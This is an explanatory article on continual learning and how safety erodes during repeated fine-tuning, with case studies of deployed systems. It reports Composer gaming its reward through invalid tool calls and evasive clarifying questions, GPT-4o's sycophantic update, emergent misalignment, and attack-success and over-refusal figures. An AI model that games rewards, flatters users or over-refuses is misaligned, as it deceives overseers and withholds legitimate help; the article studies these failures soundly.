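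An optimal algorithm provably needs perfect memory, meaning that it can reconstruct which settings still pass every earlier test. Settings that no permitted task can distinguish count as one. The proof's main condition is that the possible tasks are varied enough for some sequence of them to single out any given setting. The next task might then rule out every setting except one that the learner has lost track of. Perfect memory does not require keeping every example. In the two-request model, one stored example from task A is enough, and in a noiseless linear model, d independent examples determine the whole set of solutions.

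Their other result, that optimal continual learning is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time), is less convincing. It assumes that intersecting the acceptable sets is at least as hard as intersecting polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Their example is a linear model whose error on every data point must stay below a limit. But each point adds only two linear inequalities. A learner that keeps the data can use linear programming to efficiently find weights that satisfy them all, so forgetting in this example is due to limited memory rather than computational difficulty.

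Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory result to explain why replaying stored examples had been more reliable in published comparisons than penalizing weight changes. The stored examples approximate the set of weights that still work on earlier tasks, whereas a penalty requires an assumption about the shape of that set.

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) proves that memory must sometimes grow with the number of tasks, which neither earlier result shows. The learner sees k tasks once each, may draw unlimited examples from the current task, and must end with an error of at most ε on every task. Again, some rule is correct on all the tasks. It comes from a class with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of order d, and each data point takes b bits to store. For some such classes, every learner that succeeds with 99% probability needs memory of order kdb/ε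 bits, even if its final predictor lies outside the class.

In a simplified version of the hard case, every example in the first k tasks has the label 1, so a learner that always outputs 1 is correct on all of them. The last task then gives the label 0 to many other items from the category of one earlier task. To stay correct on that earlier task, the learner needs a record of which items had the label 1. Since the last task could have used any of the k categories, the learner must have stored the items for all of them.

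The memory in this theorem includes the model's weights. With 100 tasks, d = 1,000, 1,000 bits per data point, 1% error and the constant set to 1, the bound is 1.25 gigabytes. A nine-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 18 gigabytes, so the theorem doesn't show that large models must forget. It also doesn't show that gradient descent will use their spare capacity to remember earlier tasks.

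Revisiting old tasks sharply reduces the memory requirement. With c passes over the whole sequence, memory of order (k/ε)^(2/c) × db is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and 1% error, the factor in front of db is 10,000 for two passes, 100 for four and 10 for eight. The learner then needs little memory, but someone must store the old data or be able to collect it again.

### When keeping the past slows learning

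Old data can also interfere with learning. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a learner by its average lifelong error, which is its expected loss on the next observation, averaged over its lifetime. Subtracting the best achievable loss on each task gives the average regret.

They compare two learners that do the same amount of computation per step. The joint learner trains on a mixture of all the data so far, in proportion to how long each task lasted. The independent learner resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on current data. Two quantities determine which does better:

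- Instability is the joint learner's loss on the current task minus the independent learner's, after both have converged.
- Transient error is a learner's average extra loss during a task compared with its own converged loss.

The joint learner's advantage on a task is exactly the difference in transient error (independent minus joint) minus the instability. Resetting costs a lot at first, but the average cost shrinks as the task goes on, while instability stays. If average instability is positive and each learner's total transient cost grows more slowly than task length, there is a critical task duration beyond which the joint learner does worse:

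critical duration = (total transient cost of the independent learner − that of the joint learner) / instability.

For example, say the independent learner loses 300 units in total before it converges, the joint learner loses 50, and instability is 0.05. The critical duration is then 5,000 steps. The joint learner is ahead by 0.05 per step at 2,500 steps and behind by 0.025 per step at 10,000.

Lanzillota and colleagues tested this on neural networks. On CLEAR, a set of photographs of the same ten classes from 2004 to 2014, the joint learner's average accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 46.5% for the independent learner. The joint learner's lead shrank from 22 points to about 10 when each task lasted four times as long. On five unrelated image datasets, the joint learner averaged 43.0% and the independent learner 47.0%. On ten robot tasks, their average success rates were 27% and 51%, respectively.

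A compromise is to keep only recent tasks. In a simulation where the best parameters drifted at random, the ideal number of tasks to keep was 173 if each task lasted one step, 17 for ten steps, two for 100 and one for 1,000.

These scores measure performance on the current task only. Lanzillota and colleagues limit their claims to real-time performance and say that joint training remains the right standard where memory matters for more than that. Refusing harmful requests is such a case. Even when harmful requests keep arriving, they have little effect on an average. If they make up one request in a thousand and the loss runs from 0 to 1, a model that stops refusing them altogether adds at most 0.001 to its average error. On the five image datasets, discarding the past improved average accuracy by 0.04, forty times as much.

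## Experiments on safety during sequential fine-tuning

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained language model on harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests more often. They studied single fine-tuning runs, but a deployed model may go through many.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three harmless tasks, one after another: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each run used 5,000 examples to train a LoRA adapter, which they merged into the weights before the next run. After every run, they gave the model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and a classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The table shows the attack success rate after the third run for all six task orders.

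| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, questions | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Questions, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Mean of the six orders | 68.7% | 33.5% |

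Both models became less safe in every order. Random variation between training runs can't explain the large gaps between orders, because repeating one order with three random seeds gave standard deviations of only 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama.

The task scores showed no problem. On a 100-point measure of how closely the model's code matches the correct code, Mistral's score rose from 9.8 to 54.1 and Llama's from 7.3 to 52.8. Scores on earlier tasks fell by at most 2.3 points on average from their best. The same thing happened in the two-weight model of the previous section.

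Some users might even have preferred the less safe models. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused 72.4% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. Afterwards it refused 12.3%. Fine-tuning had made the model more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests.

### How much damage each run does

On Llama, the attack success rate after the question-answering run was 10.4% when that task came first and averaged 47.7% when it came last. This comparison exaggerates the effect of order, because training on code and summaries had already raised the rate to 30.4% before the last run began. The next table shows how many percentage points each run added to Llama's rate, averaged over the orders with that task in that position.

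| Task | As first run | As second run | As third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +24.6 | +6.7 | −8.3 |
| Summaries | +22.9 | +5.8 | +2.5 |
| Questions | +4.6 | +7.1 | +17.3 |

Question answering still did almost four times as much damage when it came last as when it came first. Code training raised the rate sharply when it came first and lowered it when it came last. A developer therefore can't measure a dataset's effect on a fresh model and assume it will be the same on a model with a different history.

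The first run caused most of the increase. Averaged over all tasks, it raised the rate by 17.4 points on Llama, compared with 6.5 for the second run and 3.8 for the third. On Mistral, the third run lowered the rate by about 2 points.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found a different pattern on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained it on medicine, law, code, finance and general science in turn, and measured safety with a score that averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The score fell by 13.1, 16.8, 17.9, 10.9 and 7.8 points in the five runs. Safety therefore does not erode along one curve that a developer could extrapolate. It can also erode without varied tasks. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three runs, the attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

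### Two ways to use stored safety examples

Replay reduced the damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They used the examples in two ways:

- Training on supplied answers makes the stored answers more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
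- Output matching, or distillation, keeps the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) close to those the original model gives on the same text.

The loss for each run was

task loss + β × (loss on supplied answers) + α × (mean squared difference in logits),

with α and β each set to 0 or 1. The table gives averages over three of the six orders. XSTest is another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

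| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Output matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
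| Output matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training on supplied answers almost eliminated harmful responses, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Suppose Mistral receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are like those in HarmBench and 1,000 are like those in OR-Bench-Hard. Training on supplied answers would prevent about 46 more harmful responses than output matching, but it would also cause 483 more wrongful refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 46 responses would do.

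On Llama, combining the two methods kept the attack success rate near 1% and cut over-refusal on XSTest from 24.9% to 10.5%. The combination worked less well on Mistral, where harmful responses rose from 1.0% to 7.1% and OR-Bench-Hard refusals fell only from 66.4% to 60.5%. When the stored examples included equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was 11 to 15 points lower in the two orders tested, but its attack success rate was 1 to 6 points higher.

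The task scores again did not reflect these differences. Mistral's mean code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every version of the loss.

### Preserving a model also preserves its faults

Output matching kept each model close to its original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Both results count as successes if the comparator is the original model.

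Choosing the stored examples carefully did not solve this. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the original model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. The original model's outputs on those examples were good, but matching them also kept the fine-tuned model close to its old behaviour on other requests.

Output matching looks much better when the model it imitates is safer. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no prior safety training, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on one harmless task, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with six methods from research on forgetting. One of the six, Dark Experience Replay, is the output matching that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, except that here it imitates the newly safety-trained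 model. The table shows the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Output matching on stored examples (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Replay with partial unlearning (Refresh) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Removing conflicting parts of updates (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
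| Matching internal states on new data (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Merging weights after training (MagMax) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Penalising changes to important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

The three methods that store safety examples did best. EWC, which uses the diagonal approximation from the previous section, left the model unsafe after mathematics training and reduced its code score from 20.7% to 8.5%. These results fit Knoblauch and colleagues' explanation that stored examples describe the acceptable weights better than a penalty can.

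In a harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics training data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues reduced the number of stored examples from 250 to 50, and DER's attack success rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. When the harmful share increased from a tenth to a fifth, the rate for LwF, which stores no examples, jumped from 2.7% to 55.6%, while the rate for DER with all 250 examples rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

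Over-refusal also increased here. When a tenth of the data was harmful, DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests, depending on the task, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF refused only 1% to 3%. But LwF's attack success rates in this test are identical to its clean-data figures for all three tasks, which may be a copying error.

These experiments cover one fine-tuning run after safety training, so they can't show whether 50 examples would still be enough after ten runs. They also show that output matching requires someone to first produce a good model to match.

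### Why internal similarity is a poor guide

Testing a model on thousands of requests after every fine-tuning run takes time. A faster check might compare the model's internal representations with the original's. In earlier research on many open models, a single direction in the internal activations seemed to control refusal, and removing it made the models answer harmful requests, so the check could start with that direction.

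Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated this direction at one layer by subtracting the average activations for 112 harmless prompts from those for 112 harmful ones. They then measured its cosine similarity to the original model's direction, where 1 means the two point the same way.

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: attack success | Llama: similarity | Llama: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
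| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Output matching | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

The safest models had moved furthest from the original. On Mistral, training with no replay and training on supplied answers turned the direction by almost the same amount, but one model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%. Similarity measures how far the direction has turned, not whether the change made the model safer.

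The direction may also stop controlling refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed it from Llama after output matching, 71% of the refusals disappeared. After training on supplied answers, removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%. Refusal in that model might depend on several directions, or on one at a different layer. They tested only one layer per model, so they could not tell which.

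*RefusalGuard* (2026) is more optimistic about internal similarity. It attributes the loss of safety to drift and distortion in the representations that produce refusal, and protects those representations during fine-tuning. The resulting models had attack success rates comparable to the original model's. The two findings are compatible, since keeping the original's representations is one way to keep its behaviour. But there are other ways to get a safe model, and keeping the representations of a model like Mistral would preserve a high rate of harmful compliance.

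### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

An alternative to storing safety examples is to filter the new task's training examples, as Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. For each example, they calculated the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly that example would change the model's weights. From each batch, they kept the 20% of examples whose gradient sizes were closest to the median, after discarding those with unusually high or low loss.

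The experiments used three models, each trained on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rates below are averages over the four stages and three random seeds.

| Model | All examples | Random sample | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
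| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Part of the benefit may come from training on less data. If the random samples were the same size as the selected ones, this effect accounts for almost half of the improvement on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, and about a fifth on Qwen2.5. Selecting by gradient still made a clear difference on all three models, and average task scores stayed about the same or improved. Selecting by gradient increased training time by about half.

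The examples with the largest gradients had unusually short answers, not harmful or strange content. In an audit of the general instructions, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate group. The models had learned to give long answers in their earlier training, so a one-word answer produced a large gradient. Bach and colleagues suggest that these examples push the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. Their measurements support this only weakly. Even in the parts of the network where the effect was clearest, the correlations between the size of a gradient and how far it points in that direction were 0.18 to 0.41.

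Limiting the size of each update while keeping every example was much less effective, reducing the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%. Penalising differences from the safety-trained model's outputs also did little, with a 43.6% attack success rate on Llama-3.1. That method used no safety examples, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado matched outputs on stored harmful requests, where the differences matter most.

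Task order had a large effect here too. In two other orders, the selection method's attack success rate on Llama-3.1 was 1.0% and 0.8%, compared with 18.3% in the table. All three orders began with general instructions. Bach and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so a model trained on moderate gradients may be safer partly because it refuses more requests of every kind.

### Protecting directions in the weights

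SafeAnchor, proposed by Guo and colleagues, tries to find the part of the weights responsible for safety and limit how much new training changes it. It measures which directions in the LoRA weights most affect the probability of the correct answers to 500 safety examples. On average, about eight directions accounted for 90% of the total measured effect. During training, SafeAnchor removes most or all of each update's component along the protected directions.

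In the two-weight model, this would mean protecting w₁ and training only w₂ on the harmless request, which solves both tasks. In a deep network, the directions are only a local approximation, and they shift as the weights change. SafeAnchor recalculates them after every run and merges the old and new sets, but the merge can discard some old directions.

Llama-2-7B-Chat started with a safety score of 91.4. After fine-tuning on medicine, law and code, it scored 85.2 with SafeAnchor and 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. Domain performance was only 1.3 points lower with SafeAnchor. After five domains, the safety score with SafeAnchor was 81.6, a drop of about 2 points per run. At that rate, it would fall by almost 40 points over twenty runs.

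SafeAnchor's design helps explain why a slow decline in safety can continue. It also penalises changes in the model's outputs on safety examples, but it compares each model with its predecessor rather than with the original, so a small loss of safety in one run becomes part of the standard for the next.

To catch safety loss that training did not prevent, SafeAnchor measures the model's refusal rate on 200 harmful requests after each run. If the rate is below 95% of the original model's, SafeAnchor trains the model on safety examples for 200 steps. It can repeat this once, then moves on to the next domain whatever the result, so the refusal rate is not guaranteed to stay above the 95% threshold.

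Several of the published figures look doubtful. The starting score of 91.4 is an average of three percentages, so the model must have scored at least 74% on the truthfulness test, even if its scores for refusal and freedom from bias were perfect. Bach and colleagues measured 38% to 43% on the same test for newer models after fine-tuning, though their scoring may differ. The score of 24.9 for ordinary fine-tuning after five domains is also hard to explain because freedom from bias and truthfulness would both have to drop sharply along with refusal. Guo and colleagues tested all six orders of the first three domains and found that ordinary fine-tuning always ended between 40.5 and 44.9, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments on Llama-3 produced a far wider range. Another group would need to repeat the experiment before a developer could rely on its numbers.

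Other evidence on protective methods is mixed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried SafeLoRA, which projects completed updates onto directions associated with safety training. On Llama, it lowered the attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 11.1% to 43.7%. With the same setting, it made Mistral slightly less safe.

Vaccine, a method that prepares a model before fine-tuning, helped in experiments by Guo and colleagues. But *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports an attack success rate of up to 99% with Vaccine, and argues that Vaccine's perturbations push the model towards harmful behaviour when the training data contain no harmful examples. A published defence may therefore not help on a different dataset, and may even do harm.

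### What the provable methods bound

Some recent methods come with a mathematical limit on how much a precisely defined measure of safety can change, but that measure may not be the rate of harmful answers.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, restrict how many safety examples may get worse. For each stored example i, let Δᵢ be the increase in the loss on its safe answer since the reference model. They require that

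share of examples with Δᵢ > τ ≤ α.

The experiments use τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Under the paper's definition of loss, an increase of 0.1 makes the safe answer about 10% less probable, so at most 5% of the examples may have a larger drop in that probability.

Gradient descent cannot use a count that jumps from 0 to 1, so the method replaces it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller: the average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), where β is 10. Because β × τ equals 1, this simplifies to the average of max(10Δᵢ, 0). The method therefore keeps the average increase, with improvements counted as zero, below 0.005. This also enforces the limit on the share, since more than 5% of examples with increases above 0.1 would bring the average above 0.005. Despite the paper's title, its main experiments control an average, though one in which improvements on some examples cannot offset losses on others.

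To enforce the limit, the method adjusts each fine-tuning step as little as possible. Write g for the smoothed quantity minus α, so that the limit holds when g ≤ 0. The training direction must satisfy

rate of change of g ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant. At the start g is −0.05, and the condition implies g(t) ≤ −0.05 × exp(−κt). Training can use up the remaining slack more and more slowly but can never cross the limit.

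This proof assumes exact gradients and continuous training. In practice, the method estimates g and its gradient from small random batches and moves in finite steps. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling noise can cause violations. They also set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, which to a first approximation lets a single step use up all the remaining slack, so even a small error can push the model over the limit.

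Each test of the method was a single run in which half the training examples were harmful. The reference for each open model was a version of that model with additional safety training. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the reference gave harmful responses to 35.0% of the test requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this rate to between 54% and 64%, while the new method kept it between 34% and 36%. However, the new method's accuracy on mathematics was 26.7%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

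The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the new method depends on its reference model. The additional safety training had raised that model's rate of harmful responses from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the new method then kept the rate near this higher level, between 77.6% and 79.4%.

The choice of reference matters even more over several runs. If each run uses the previous model as its reference, the average increase can grow by 0.005 per run. After ten runs it can reach 0.05, at which point the guarantee allows up to half of the examples to have lost more than 0.1. With one fixed reference, that limit stays at 5% of the examples.

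*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for repeated updates. The method looks for a region of weight settings around the current model that all meet a stated requirement, such as an error rate of at most δ on a certain task. A developer can then train on any data with any algorithm and, if the new weights fall outside the region, move them to the nearest point in it.

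In the two-weight model, for example, suppose the loss on the harmful request must be at most 0.04. This holds whenever w₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever w₂ is. Ordinary training on the harmless request ends at (0.64, −0.48), where w₁ is too low. The nearest permitted point is (0.8, −0.48), where the loss is exactly 0.04 on the harmful request and 0.009 on the harmless one. Further training within the permitted range could reduce the loss on the harmless request to zero.

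With several tasks, the model must stay where all their regions overlap, as in Knoblauch and colleagues' account of forgetting. For each task, the new method stores a simple shape, such as a box, that lies inside the set of acceptable settings. A box is easy to store but usually leaves out many acceptable settings, and each additional task can shrink the overlap but not enlarge it. In the extreme case, the region contains only the current model, so it stays safe but can't learn anything.

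The guarantee covers updates based on any data, including data that earlier versions of the model helped to create, so it avoids the difficulty with reactive tasks in training. But the requirement is defined over a fixed distribution of test inputs, so the guarantee does not cover new kinds of requests that users start to send. It also limits only an average over that distribution, and it can fail with some probability because the developer has a finite sample.

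In the experiments, the requirement was accuracy on a particular task. The tests included handwritten digits, small photographs, hate-speech classification and adaptation to new languages. To apply the method to a chatbot's refusals, a developer would have to express "harmful answer" as a measurable function and bound it for every setting in the region at once, which a bound on classification accuracy does not do for free-form text.

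### Changes that refusal tests can miss

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave some disturbing answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the code alone was not responsible. The model still refused most harmful requests, so measuring only the attack success rate would have missed most of the change.

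Even refusal is hard to measure precisely. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used classifiers to identify harmful responses and refusals, with no human check of the classifiers' errors. They also used a fixed set of harmful requests, whereas a determined attacker keeps trying new wordings. Guo and colleagues tested this kind of attack by adding automatically optimised text to harmful requests. Models trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of these requests, compared with 31.2% for models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The attack was a weaker version than usual, so a full attack would probably succeed more often.

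Apart from GPT-4o, the models in these experiments had at most about nine billion parameters. No sequence was longer than five runs, which is about one year of updates to a commercial model at the pace OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Each run used only 5,000 examples.

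## Observations of deployed systems that are updated repeatedly

Some companies retrain deployed models far more often than researchers did in the fine-tuning experiments. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its models on users' reactions several times a day. OpenAI also trains on users' reactions, though less often. Both have published accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

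OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the first users to get the update had it for about five days.

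The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed memory (what ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations) and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.92 and the flattering answer gets 0.66. A change that raises the share of ratings to 40% still leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.84 to 0.72. A second change that also adds 20 percentage points gives the same result if the developer tests it without the first. With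 both changes, ratings make up 60% of the reward, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.76.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which used fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it, and the safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

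The A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault because its measures included the same kind of ratings that the new reward used. If a proxy loss has the same error in training and in testing, a good test result gives no evidence about that error. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the day after the rollback began, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update may have had low regret on the new reward, since the best model by that measure could have been sycophantic too. The tasks were also partly reactive, because the ratings were responses to ChatGPT's own answers.

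OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the new one's advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the update endorsed harmful statements. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100,000 had made a serious mistake because of the update, that would be 5,000 people. An A/B test with 10,000 users would have had about a 90% chance of including none of them.

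After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early, and promised to publish the known limitations of smaller updates too. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. But someone still has to notice a fault, and OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations won't catch everything.

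### Training on live feedback at Cursor

Cursor's first model trained in this way was Tab, which predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions programmers accept.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

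0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes high-reward actions more probable and low-reward actions less probable. The method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor must release the new version and see how users react before it can calculate the next update. A cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The tasks are reactive by design because each version produces the data used to train the next.

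The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they did the same amount of work. The gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. If the old accept rate was 30%, for example, programmers would have rejected 700 of every 1,000 suggestions, and the new model would cut that to 487.

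In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs evaluations and releases the new version if they show no significant regressions.

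In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code base 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller differences could be partly due to chance.

One version every five hours is about 1,750 a year. If each cycle counted as a task, the transfer term in EWA-LL's bound with 16 representations would be 0.028 after a year, compared with 0.527 after five updates. Cursor therefore has enough tasks for the bound to be informative, but it doesn't meet the theorem's other conditions, such as a fixed list of representations.

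A new named version does not necessarily continue from the last. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it built Composer 2.5 on the same open model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The new model's weights therefore didn't inherit any faults from Composer 2's training.

### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer acts by making tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

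In the simplest policy gradient method, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. When the model usually fails at a task, training makes its failed attempts less probable. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a broken call, which is discarded, becomes more probable even though it never earns a positive reward. Cursor deliberately uses the same effect in Tab's reward, so that the model shows nothing when a programmer would probably reject the suggestion. In Composer, Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

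In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request and any one of these questions could have looked reasonable. Cursor noticed the pattern through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

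Both repairs changed the loss partway through the sequence. The broken calls would count as successes if regret were calculated with the original reward, but as failures if it were calculated with the corrected one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with, because users complain when they can't get their work done. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Cursor's automated monitoring tools found two examples in the simulated training of Composer 2.5, in which Cursor deleted features from code bases and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in the other it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API.

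The argument works for faults that users dislike and can see, but GPT-4o's test users liked the sycophantic model. A programmer may also keep code with a hidden security flaw for months, and Cursor's measure of lasting edits would count that code as a success. Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, often too soon for anyone to have found such a flaw.

The tests before each release give only partial protection. They include CursorBench, Cursor's benchmark of real programming work, but Jackson and colleagues do not mention testing whether Composer still refuses harmful requests. Small losses can also get through a check for significant regressions. If each release lowered a score by 0.02 points, the score would fall by almost 3 points in a month. Cursor can release a corrected version within hours, but faulty code that programmers have already accepted stays in their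 projects until someone fixes it.

### A verbal habit that spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a minor fault through several generations of models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. The rise did not seem especially alarming, and OpenAI began to uncover the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

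"Nerdy", a personality that users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI found that the reward for this personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

OpenAI applied that reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The personalities shared one set of weights, with no separate h for each.

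The habit could also spread through data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This is a real example of the problem described earlier for reactive tasks, where a habit can outlast the model that first had it. The evidence for the exact route is less complete, because OpenAI inferred it from rates that rose together and from the contents of the data, and did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward.

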